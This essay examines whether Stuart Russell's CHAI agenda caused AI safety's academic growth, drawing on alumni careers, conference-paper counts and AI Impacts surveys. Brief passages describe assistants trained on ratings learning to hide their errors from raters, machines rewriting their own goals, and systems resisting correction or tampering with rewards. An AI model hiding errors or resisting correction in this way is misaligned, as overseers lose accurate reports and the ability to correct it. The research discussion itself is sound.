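Other students in the second generation have gone straight to companies. Bajcsy's Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon lists two doctoral graduates, who both left in 2025, one for the self-driving company Nuro and the other for the chipmaker NVIDIA. The NVIDIA researcher's thesis was about making robots "safe and aligned" when they run on large pre-trained models.

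### The pull of the companies

Google DeepMind employs four of the people in the table, and no university employs more than one. Dragan also joined DeepMind in 2024, to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. She had co-written the first papers on assistance games and advised Hadfield-Menell, Shah and Chan, so the move left one of the agenda's most productive supervisors with much less time for Berkeley.

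The students took the agenda's ideas with them, at least in part. Shah, who works on DeepMind's technical safety team, had studied how a machine can learn to help someone without knowing at first what they want. He now looks for ways of specifying good behaviour that don't rely on a reward function. Emmons helped to show that training on people's ratings, a method AI companies use, can lead to deception when the machine sees more than the person does. If a rater sees an assistant's report of its work but never the error messages, an assistant that hides its errors earns better ratings than one that admits them. Russell's theory predicts this kind of problem, because the person's approval is only evidence of what they want and the machine can tamper with that evidence.

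Milli applied Russell's complaint about objectives to algorithms that rank social media posts. As an undergraduate, Milli had worked with Russell, Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, and the four wrote "Should Robots be Obedient?", which Timelines dates to May 2017. At Meta, Milli measures the effects of ranking algorithms, including Twitter's, and designs objectives that would do more good for society. Feeds that show people whatever they click on are already in use, and they are a familiar example of a badly chosen objective.

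A researcher at a company can influence systems that millions of people use. But companies don't award doctorates, and Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what their staff could publish from about 2022. One former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering, and said this affected which projects people would start. This is only one person's account, but if he is right, some of what CHAI's graduates learn at companies never reaches the students who might build on it.

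Graduates who join companies may also get less access to models than they expect. According to Transformer, some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

Companies recruit from every branch of AI, however, so the table is not evidence that universities turned safety researchers away. The table doesn't record who applied for faculty posts and failed. Gleave and Hendrycks each founded an organisation, which suggests they had ambitions that an assistant professorship might not have satisfied. BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI laboratory that includes CHAI, listed AI safety among the subjects of its new doctoral graduates, alongside robotics and computer vision. The announcement was congratulatory, but it included safety without any special explanation.

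### Students who were already worried

Many of these people were worried about AI before they arrived, so Russell's centre deserves credit only for the difference it made to them. Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student of Russell's, had co-founded a discussion society on existential risk at Oxford that met at Bostrom's institute. Erik Jenner described himself as passionate about effective altruism when he came as an intern, and later returned for a doctorate. Beth Barnes, an intern in CHAI's first cohort in 2017, had co-founded a student society at Cambridge affiliated with CSER. She later founded METR, where Chan now works.

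Filan is an especially clear case, because he was already doing AI safety research in the style of the outside community before he became Russell's student. In 2016 he worked with Marcus Hutter and others on whether a capable machine would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. They found that it would refrain only if it anticipates the consequences of the change and judges them by its current goals. For example, such a machine with the goal of making tea would predict that changing its goal would lead to less tea.

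Such students might have entered the field anyway, some through a non-profit or through Steinhardt's group once he had one. If so, CHAI mostly changed where they did their research, and it would have an impressive alumni list even if its agenda had persuaded nobody.

Others had no such history. Hadfield-Menell arrived at Berkeley in 2013 after a master's degree at MIT with Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who specialise in robot planning. CHAI, which opened three years later, says that his research at Berkeley "has taken a turn to focus more on AI safety". Because he chose Berkeley before the centre existed, his case is the best evidence that Russell and his colleagues changed someone's direction. Dennis came to CHAI from theoretical computer science.

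Shah began his doctorate in 2014 on program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs. He moved to CHAI in his fourth year, in CHAI's words "after he became convinced" that building safe AI was important. The centre let him change subject without leaving Berkeley or starting again. Once there, he turned a weekly summary of alignment research he had been writing for his colleagues into the Alignment Newsletter, which he made public in April 2018. It helped people at other universities follow research spread over forums, preprints and conferences.

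For students already worried about AI risk, CHAI probably made its biggest difference in its first four or five years, when those without a supervisor would most likely have written a thesis on something else. In 2016 they had very few professors to choose from. A student starting in 2022 could apply to Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Steinhardt at Berkeley or Duvenaud at Toronto.

A fair test would compare the applicants CHAI narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected applicants also went on to work on safety, the centre's effect was small. Neither a list of alumni nor the profiles can settle this. CHAI wrote the profiles partly for donors and applicants, and they seldom include anyone who lost interest. Kurutach, whom Russell co-supervised, is a partial exception. He wrote a thesis called *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models* and went to work on self-driving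 cars.

### Professors who came by other routes

Several professors took up safety without studying at CHAI, and their reasons help to show what would have happened without it.

Steinhardt was working on AI safety before CHAI opened. While a doctoral student at Stanford, he organised the 2016 reliability workshops and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He attributes his interest to gaps in the theory of machine learning. The theory of generalisation assumes that new data will roughly resemble the training data, and decision theory assumes that the reward function is correct. Neither assumption holds for a powerful system deployed in the world. He also thinks modern systems are too large and too widely used for any one person to reason about in detail. His view that values are "too complex to be specified by hand" is very close to Russell's, but he reached it as a statistician worried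 about unreliable models, and he treats specifying values as one problem among several. Berkeley later hired him, and CHAI now lists him as an affiliate.

Krueger's reason is closer to Russell's public warnings. He says he wants to reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI, and that is why he studies machines that exploit faults in their reward. He trained in Montreal, where Bengio didn't yet share his concern. By December 2017 he was helping to run an alignment workshop with Hadfield-Menell and Dragan. He found allies at CHAI, but his interest in the subject didn't come from a professor there.

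Sam Bowman, a language processing researcher at New York University, is the clearest example of a professor who came to safety without Berkeley training or affiliation. In 2021 he argued that his colleagues were exaggerating the failures of language models. They meant to deflate hype, but he thought that false claims about what the models couldn't do would damage the field's credibility and leave it unprepared for much more capable systems. He started an alignment research group at NYU in 2022 and later went to work at Anthropic. He turned to safety because he saw the models improving. An assistance game would have been of little use to him because he wanted to learn how people could supervise systems that know more than they do.

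Grosse and Bengio changed their research later, after language models had shortened their estimates of how much time was left. Duvenaud had specialised in safety in about 2021, but he had helped run workshops with Hadfield-Menell in 2016 and 2017, so Toronto already had some link to CHAI. The researchers who moved before 2018 were young and already worried, while the established professors mostly moved after seeing what the models could do. Duvenaud's reasons are less clear, but none of the other five professors gives Russell's agenda as the main reason, and Bengio had read *Human Compatible* without changing his research.

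Judging by the dates, language models probably caused most of the conversions among senior academics. Russell may also have had an influence, because Hadfield-Menell got his post at MIT before any of those conversions. For several years Hadfield-Menell was one of very few people hired by a leading department specifically to work on alignment.

Whole departments are harder to compare because few lack a connection to CHAI. Its affiliates include professors of philosophy, sociology and economics, as well as computer scientists such as Zhijing Jin, a new professor at Toronto who studies the safety of groups of language models. Affiliation is too loose a tie to show that the centre caused anyone's interest in safety.

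Researchers at Oregon State took up AI safety early. Thomas Dietterich was organising workshops there in 2016, and Turner was writing a doctoral thesis on alignment while Mohan was still a postdoc at CHAI. Turner proposed that a machine should finish its task without much changing its ability to do other tasks. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer carry it to another room, so this rule discourages the damage even though nobody told the robot that vases matter. Turner spent a summer as an intern at CHAI, but Oregon State had given him the freedom to pursue the idea.

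Stanford has a centre for AI safety that grew partly out of engineering. Stanford's *Our People* lists three directors: Clark Barrett, a computer scientist, and Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer, both of the department of aeronautics and astronautics. The centre's staff work on subjects such as the safety validation of autonomous systems. Like the engineers who ran the SafeAI workshops, they could have come to the subject without Russell's agenda.

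Hadfield-Menell was teaching at MIT from 2021, while Harvard had no CHAI graduate in a comparable post until Casper arrived, yet students at both universities set up alignment groups. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported success with outreach that focused on the technically interesting parts of alignment and said less about its altruistic importance. The universities are only a couple of miles apart and the organisers worked together, so this is far from a controlled experiment. But Harvard's students evidently became interested without a professor from Russell's line, though they needed one to supervise them, and the first came several years later, to the school of government.

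## What the record of published papers shows

Universities appoint AI professors a few at a time, but the large conferences accept thousands of papers a year, so a count of safety papers in the main tracks is the broadest test of academic acceptance. The result depends heavily on the definition of safety, and counts for roughly the same years range from about 2,000 papers to about 56,000.

### From 34 papers to 1,282

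The most detailed count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a November preprint. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they measured the field's growth as a step in that argument. They collected 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 76% came from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, 21% from three conferences on language processing, and 2.5% from three on the ethics and social effects of AI.

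They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies and from recent research agendas. Two versions of a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then sorted the papers in two stages:

- **Screening.** The model read each title and abstract and put the paper under safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a paper dropped here was lost for good. It kept 3,172 safety papers.
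- **Confirmation.** A later version, with much longer instructions, judged whether safety was a side note in each paper, one of two equal goals, or the main goal. Papers with safety as a side note dropped out, which left 2,182.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
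| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety's share of conference papers rose by 5.9 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, with 4.9 of those points coming after 2023. The conferences nearly tripled in size over the period, but that explains little of the growth in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025.

The share jumped in 2024, the first year in which researchers at all of these conferences could have written their papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AAAI and ICLR had already taken their 2023 submissions by then, since conferences take submissions months before they meet.

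Russell's agenda could still have had a delayed effect. By 2023 Hadfield-Menell had a group at MIT, and safety workshops had been running at these conferences for years. A subject can absorb newcomers faster when it already has some supervisors and knowledgeable reviewers. If so, the agenda still had little effect on the main tracks until language models arrived. Six years after Russell's first public warnings and four years after CHAI opened, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers, or about one paper in 204.

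Silva and Oduro counted 318 AI ethics papers in 2020, nine times as many as safety papers, and 1,213 in 2025. Reviewers were therefore accepting many papers about harm from AI before most people had heard of language models. Ethics kept a share of between 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook it only in 2025.

About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics venues. This is strong evidence that ordinary reviewers now accept safety papers, but safety is still not a recognised branch of computer science. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 conference papers using the categories of CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications. The five categories were AI, computer vision, machine learning,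 language processing, and web search with information retrieval. A professor's safety papers can help a department in such a ranking only if they are counted under another category.

### How much the count depends on its definition

The weakest step in the preprint is the judgement of how central safety is to a paper. To check it, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Gemma 4, code a sample of papers with the same instructions. The two models agreed 85% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because both models answered yes for most papers and would often have agreed by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

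kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.46 implies that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance, since (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46. Their agreement beyond chance was therefore less than half the maximum possible. An alternative statistic that handles lopsided answers better gave 0.79. One of the study's two researchers also reviewed the 34 papers on which the models disagreed at this step, and agreed with the study's own model on 29. That is reassuring, but the reviewer had helped design the classification.

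These errors matter more for 2020 than for 2025. If the models had missed 20 papers in 2020, the true share would have been 0.8%, so the claim that safety's share grew thirteenfold is unreliable. The late jump is much more reliable. Even if half of the 1,282 papers from 2025 were wrongly counted, the share would be 3.2%, still more than twice the 2023 share.

The definition is a more serious problem, because it makes the result depend partly on language models. Silva and Oduro count a paper on tricking a chatbot as safety, but a paper on tricking an image classifier as reliability. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2020 and jailbroke chatbots in 2025 would have entered the safety count without changing subject very much. Attacks and defences make up about a quarter of the safety papers, so this could account for much of the growth. The count is therefore biased towards the language-model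 explanation over Russell's.

The choice of conferences also undercounts the work of Russell's group. The ten leave out IJCAI, which published the off-switch paper, and the human-robot interaction conference that gave CHAI a prize in 2020. Because the models read only titles and abstracts, they could easily have put CHAI papers framed as robotics or inverse reinforcement learning under general machine learning. Adding a few dozen such papers would make Russell's group look more important in the early years but would hardly change the totals for 2024 and 2025.

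A broader definition produces a very different list of papers. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* counts robustness and verification of any AI system as safety. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety's share, 2.8%, is close to the 3.1% in the preprint for the same six years. But when Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* had put under safety, their own method agreed on only 27%. It put 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two methods agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

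Of the 9,634 people in Roytburg and Miller's collection who wrote only on safety, 8,401, or 87%, had a single paper in it. Some were students who will publish again, but about twenty people who trained in CHAI's circle can't have supervised more than a small fraction of these authors.

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University. Its *ai safety* lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The number of American articles grew by 66% over those years and the number of Chinese articles by 365%. Both increases are far smaller than the seventeenfold rise the preprint reports between 2020 and 2024. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* nevertheless describes safety as a small share of AI research in both countries.

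On the broad definition, safety was already a large subject in 2019, but engineers and statisticians would have done most of that work without Russell. On the narrow definition, it was tiny until language models arrived. Either way, Russell's agenda was probably not the main cause of the number of papers.

### Growth before 2020

An early effect of Russell's agenda would have appeared between 2015 and 2019, before Silva and Oduro's data begin. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work published from 1985 to 2019. They included AI ethics and AI policy as well as technical subjects such as explainability, fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They don't give a total, but 3,052 of the works had "machine learning"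 as a keyword.

Juric and colleagues found a marked increase in safety papers since 2015, the year of the open letter and of Musk's grants, but most of it came from work on explainability and interpretability. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers, and the common keywords included decision trees, genetic algorithms and fuzzy systems (programs that reason with degrees of truth). Many of these papers must have come from engineers who wanted a program's decisions to be easier to follow. Value alignment was a small topic, but Juric and colleagues saw it growing suddenly "from relative obscurity" and thought it the most important subject in the long run.

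The search terms make the early history hard to interpret. A work counted under value alignment only if it contained the word "ethics", which a technical paper on assistance games might never use. Works on "friendly AI", or on AI and existential risk, were counted under AI ethics, where the numbers had been rising since 2003, and quickly since 2010. Some of the outside community's writing was therefore in a category that was already growing before Russell spoke up, although that category also included a great deal of ordinary machine ethics.

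In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers. On 1 November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for terms for AI combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which produced 2,666 candidates. They read these and removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They also found papers by following references from influential work. They found growth since 2016, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason.

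The researchers wanted to show that safety research is much wider than the fear of extinction, and using "robust" as a search term was bound to help. The most common risk in their collection was noise and outliers, meaning data with errors or extreme values. The least common of the eight was undesirable behaviour, which includes machines that resist correction, tamper with their own rewards or threaten humanity. The two papers they chose, by number of citations, to represent system misspecification were about deleting data from a trained model and retraining it quickly, although the category's name sounds like Russell's complaint about badly chosen objectives.

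One of their findings favours Russell. Early work on safer training for simulated agents mostly addressed technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noticed that researchers had begun to state explicitly in recent papers that a machine's reward should match human goals. Russell had been asking for this change of attitude, and it happened before their search ended in 2023. They don't say what caused it.

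*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of value alignment alone, is the closest match to Russell's subject. It considered 172 papers in its coding stage and analysed 85 in full. It dates the start of steady publication to around 2015, a year after Russell, by his own recollection, began to speak of aligning goals. In the published record, this is the best timing evidence for Russell's influence. But a search for a phrase finds little from before people used it, and researchers had already discussed the problem under names such as machine ethics and friendly AI. The review may have dated the vocabulary more than the subject.

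None of these studies divides its yearly counts by the growing number of AI papers, so some of the increase reflects the growth of AI as a whole. The timing also does not establish that Russell caused the increase, since his essays coincided with Bostrom's book, Musk's grants and the spread of deep learning. Russell may well have helped to start a small literature on value alignment in those years. The larger growth was in research on explanation and robustness, which had other supporters.

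### What the safety papers study

The contents of the papers are a better test of Russell's influence than the number of papers. The preprint assigns each safety paper one main topic and sorts the topics into seven groups.

| Group | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and monitoring | 779 | 35.7% |
| Red-teaming and resistance to attack | 549 | 25.2% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
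| Safeguards, threat models and evaluations | 259 | 11.9% |
| Oversight and value learning | 132 | 6.0% |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 37 | 1.7% |
| Governance and policy | 28 | 1.3% |

Three topics make up 72% of the papers: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and alignment training. Papers on assistance games would most naturally belong under oversight and value learning, or under agent foundations, the study of how an ideal rational agent should decide. Those two groups have 169 papers, or 7.7% of the total, and most of these probably have nothing to do with assistance games. In the oversight group, 113 papers are about supervising systems whose work is hard to check and 19 are about several machines interacting. Silva and Oduro didn't count value learning separately, although it is part of the group's name.

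The number of agent foundations papers rose only from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other areas grew much faster. Interpretability, for example, went from about 19 papers to about 417 over the same period.

Russell's defenders can claim more than 7.7%, because alignment training often relies on people's ratings of answers, so the system learns from evidence about what people want, as it would in an assistance game. Adding all 398 papers on alignment training would bring the share connected with human preferences to 26%, but that is too high. The group also includes work on removing dangerous abilities from a model, and chatbots trained on ratings usually lack the uncertainty about what people want that Russell considers essential.

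People who credit Russell with bringing safety research into academic computer science could also point to the broad list of research topics that he, Dewey and Tegmark published in 2015. Of its four headings, red-teaming fits under security, and alignment training fits under validity, which concerns whether people built the right system. Interpretability could help with verification. On that reading, most of what reviewers now accept is what Russell asked for. But the list was wide enough to include almost any work on making AI dependable, and computer security researchers had already been attacking software for decades, so a paper can fit the list without having been influenced by it.

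The methods are a harder test, because a machine can't learn what people want without evidence from people. Silva and Oduro recorded that 94% of the safety papers measured results automatically and 38% examined the inside of a model. Only about 1%, or roughly 24 papers in six years, studied human beings, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Some alignment papers use existing collections of people's ratings, which the coding may not count as human studies, so 1% probably understates how much safety research depends on human judgement, but it is still very low for a field meant to discover human preferences.

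In one case from the ethics papers, researchers found that several techniques meant to make language models less offensive, including filters for toxic language and alignment training, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The techniques failed to account for the preferences of everyone the models serve, which is the problem Russell's agenda addresses, yet the work was framed as ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro concluded that the field's idea of catastrophe depends on whose harm is at stake. Their rules classify most work on social bias as ethics, which partly explains the low number, as they acknowledge. They also checked the words that researchers used for racial harm in papers of every class, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described the harm in terms of safety.

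Papers on the dangers that most worry the outside community are nearly as scarce. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological weapons, or control, which means containing a model that may be working against its owners. Many researchers on these subjects publish online or through companies, so more of this work exists than the conference count suggests. Reviewers seem to have mostly accepted work on current models that a researcher can finish in months and score against a benchmark, rather than work on Russell's remedy or the community's worst fears.

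About 37% of the safety papers described no harm in their abstracts. This could be a sign of acceptance, since researchers in a mature subject don't need to justify it in every paper. Few database papers, for example, begin by explaining why data matter. It could equally mean that interpretability researchers are curious about how networks work and would call their subject something else if safety went out of fashion. Only 2% of interpretability papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers, which suggests that curiosity is a large part of the explanation.

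The papers' contents therefore suggest that computer science accepted a subject different from Russell's under a similar name. Its researchers share his concern that a capable system may not do what people want, and they use the word "alignment", which he helped to popularise. But most of them try to understand, attack or retrain existing systems, whereas Russell wanted to replace the foundation on which people build AI.

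### Who cites Russell, and for what

Russell's work can greatly influence researchers who don't work on assistance games, and the obvious place to look for that influence is in their references. No published study seems to have counted how often recent safety papers cite the assistance-game papers or *Human Compatible*. Silva and Oduro read titles and abstracts, which contain no references. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence.

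Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh began their search by following references from 11 papers they considered highly influential. Russell co-wrote three of them: a 2000 paper with Andrew Ng on inverse reinforcement learning, the 2015 research priorities, and the first assistance-game paper. No other researcher's agenda is so well represented in the list. This is a little evidence of Russell's influence, since it shows his standing with two specialists, but it also made their search more likely to find his work.

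They then cited the assistance-game paper as an example of research on a problem, the mismatch between a machine's goals and people's preferences. Their example of a method in the same area was a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Ng, which used inverse reinforcement learning to copy an expert's behaviour. They chose such examples by citation count. The 2004 paper built on Russell's work with Ng, and Abbeel later helped to found CHAI. So Russell's most visible technical influence in their review comes from research he did long before he had a safety agenda.

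A proper count of papers that cite Russell's safety work is quite feasible, and could start with Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers, whose labels they plan to release. For earlier years, it could use the database Riedel and Deibel published in December 2020, which covers research motivated by the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. A program could match every paper's references against a fixed list of Russell's work, consisting of the research priorities, the papers on assistance games, the off switch and reward design, and *Human Compatible*. It should also look for other safety works, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the 2017 paper on training machines from human preferences, because a number for Russell alone would mean little.

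People would then have to read the passages and record what each citation is for:

- **Motivation.** The paper names Russell in its opening lines to show that serious people worry about the problem.
- **Definition.** The paper uses his account of what alignment is or why it is hard.
- **Method.** The paper extends an assistance game, or tests a machine that is uncertain about its reward.
- **Criticism.** The paper argues that his approach fails.

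If most papers cited Russell for motivation, his agenda would have made the subject respectable without directing the research. Many citations for method would mean that researchers had adopted the technical programme. The count should separate papers by people with a tie to CHAI from the rest, since citations by Russell's own students would be weak evidence of wider influence. It should also compare papers from before and after 2023. If the share citing him fell as the number of papers grew rapidly, the newcomers probably entered the field for another reason.

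A low citation count wouldn't prove that Russell had little influence, because researchers stop citing ideas that everybody knows. Someone who learned from the opening pages of Russell and Norvig's textbook that a fixed objective is dangerous might repeat the point without citing it. The readers should therefore also take a random sample of papers that don't cite Russell and look for his argument in them. With 400 papers, an estimate of around 5% would be accurate to within about two percentage points. Finding the argument there wouldn't prove that it came from him, since he wasn't the first to make it. The idea that a machine should remain uncertain about its objective is a better marker of his influence, because it is much more distinctively his.

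## What AI researchers say about safety

Researchers can think safety is important for years without publishing on it, so the surge in safety papers after 2023 doesn't show when their opinions changed. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about their views since 2016. It emails people who have recently published at leading AI venues and repeats most of its questions each time.

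*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described the 2016 survey. AI Impacts published the next one on its website as *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published the latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. By then the answers were more than 18 months old, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

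| Survey | Fieldwork | Who received it | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 of about 4,271 | 17% |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at six venues in 2023 | 2,052 of 19,874 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

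The six venues are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

Two of the questions are relevant to academic acceptance. In one, respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with its current priority. AI Impacts defined this research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than making it more capable, and gave as examples research on making machine learning easier to interpret, long-term risks to human existence, formal verification and policy.

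AI Impacts also had survey respondents read an excerpt, attributed to Russell, from his 2014 essay for Edge. In it, he warns about incomplete objectives and machines that protect themselves. AI Impacts then asked, "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" It also asked how valuable it would be to work on the problem today and how hard the problem is, both compared with other problems in AI.

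| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | 47% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| Working on it today is more or much more valuable than working on other problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

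The 2016 figures come from the results table in Grace and colleagues' paper. The paper's text gives the share wanting more safety research as 48%, and AI Impacts later gave it as 49%. The table also shortens the answer "very important" to "important", but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the longer wording. These differences matter little compared with a rise of about 20 points.

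### The rise came before ChatGPT

The 2022 survey closed almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain any of the rise between 2016 and 2022. Chance probably doesn't explain it either. Each person answered only some of the questions, but even if only 100 people had answered the one on priorities in each year, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by luck) would be about 7 points, or about a third of the actual gap.

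A survey between those two narrows down when opinion changed. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, and several colleagues questioned machine-learning researchers again. They published the forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and the attitudes in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the researchers surveyed, 68% wanted AI safety prioritised more, almost the same share as AI Impacts found in 2022 and 2023.

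If the 2019 figure is comparable, nearly all of the change happened within about three and a half years of the first survey, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and before the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. *Human Compatible* was published only in October 2019, so few respondents can have read it. Russell's influence in those years therefore came mainly through his essays, the open letter, his talks, and CHAI's early papers.

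But Zhang and colleagues described safety differently, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operator's intentions. Few people would object to that, whereas AI Impacts' definition mentioned risks to human existence. The milder wording may have added several points to Zhang and colleagues' result. If so, more of the rise came between 2019 and 2022, when the textbook, the book and GPT-3 could all have contributed.

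A small change of wording seems to make little difference. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents an extra example of safety research, on reducing bias in AI models, and Grace and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to their answers (p = 0.56). This is only mild reassurance about the 2019 wording, which differed more from the original.

### Whether Russell could have caused it

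AI Impacts had no survey from before Russell's agenda. By May 2016 Russell had been warning the public for two years, and thousands of people had signed the open letter, so he may already have influenced some of the 47%. The closest earlier evidence is the sceptical report of the 2009 AAAI panel, which gives no percentages.

Deep learning, which improved quickly in the same years, is the obvious alternative explanation. Its progress could have increased support for safety research by convincing researchers that human-level machines were near. But their forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, while they became much keener on safety. AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey.

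AI progress could also have raised support for safety research by putting flawed systems into cars, courts and hospitals, and the surveys can't rule this out. A respondent worried about biased software could have asked for more safety research in 2022, because AI Impacts' definition included interpretability and policy. Fairness research grew in those years, so at least some respondents probably had this in mind. Concern about AI ethics could therefore explain much of the rise in support, and Russell's work may have had no part in it.

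The survey question about Russell's argument should be the better test of his influence, because it concerns his particular diagnosis. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents calling the problem at least very important rose by 19 percentage points, and the share wanting more safety research rose by 22. If his essays had been the main cause, one might expect support for his argument to have grown more than support for safety research in general, and it didn't. But the two would also have risen together if his argument was what made safety in general attractive.

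The largest change was in how researchers judged the timing. In 2016, 70% thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. They apparently thought the problem was real but that it was too early to work on it. Russell attacked this attitude with his asteroid comparison in *Human Compatible*. The share calling the work less valuable fell to 40% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Of all the survey results, this decline fits his influence best, though AI Impacts didn't ask respondents why they had changed their minds.

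Agreeing with the excerpt also doesn't imply agreeing with Russell's agenda, because the excerpt describes the problem but leaves out his remedy, the assistance game. A respondent could consider the problem among the most important in the field and still think assistance games won't solve it. Because everyone saw Russell's name above the argument, the answers can't show how many people agreed because he wrote the textbook rather than because of the reasoning.

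The choice to quote Russell in the 2016 survey is slight evidence of his influence. Two of the five people behind the survey worked at Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and a third had an affiliation there. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring the work, and their funding came from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and his institute. Yet they quoted Russell when they put the case to machine-learning researchers. They didn't explain the choice, but it is what one would expect if they thought an insider's version would get a fairer hearing.

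### Who answered, and who didn't

Most people who received these surveys did not answer, and the response rate fell each time. If people who care about safety are more willing to answer, a falling response rate could raise reported support even if nobody changed their mind.

The lower response rate probably didn't produce this rise. About 21.5% of those contacted replied in 2016 and 17.3% in 2022. In the worst case, the missing 4.2% would all have said that safety research already had enough priority. The share wanting more would then be 69% × 17.3 ÷ 21.5, or about 56%, still well above 47%. This calculation doesn't cover other ways the mix of people willing to answer could have changed, for instance because the subject had become better known.

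As precautions, AI Impacts kept its invitations vague about the subject and, in 2023, offered respondents $50. After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations, though Grace's team considered the differences small. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict AI's future, notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. Their optimism could bias the answers on safety in either direction.

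In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that human-level machines would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, compared with 48.0% of those with 20 or more years in their field. The gap is modest, so the missing senior researchers matter less for the survey's averages than for academic acceptance, since they sit on hiring committees.

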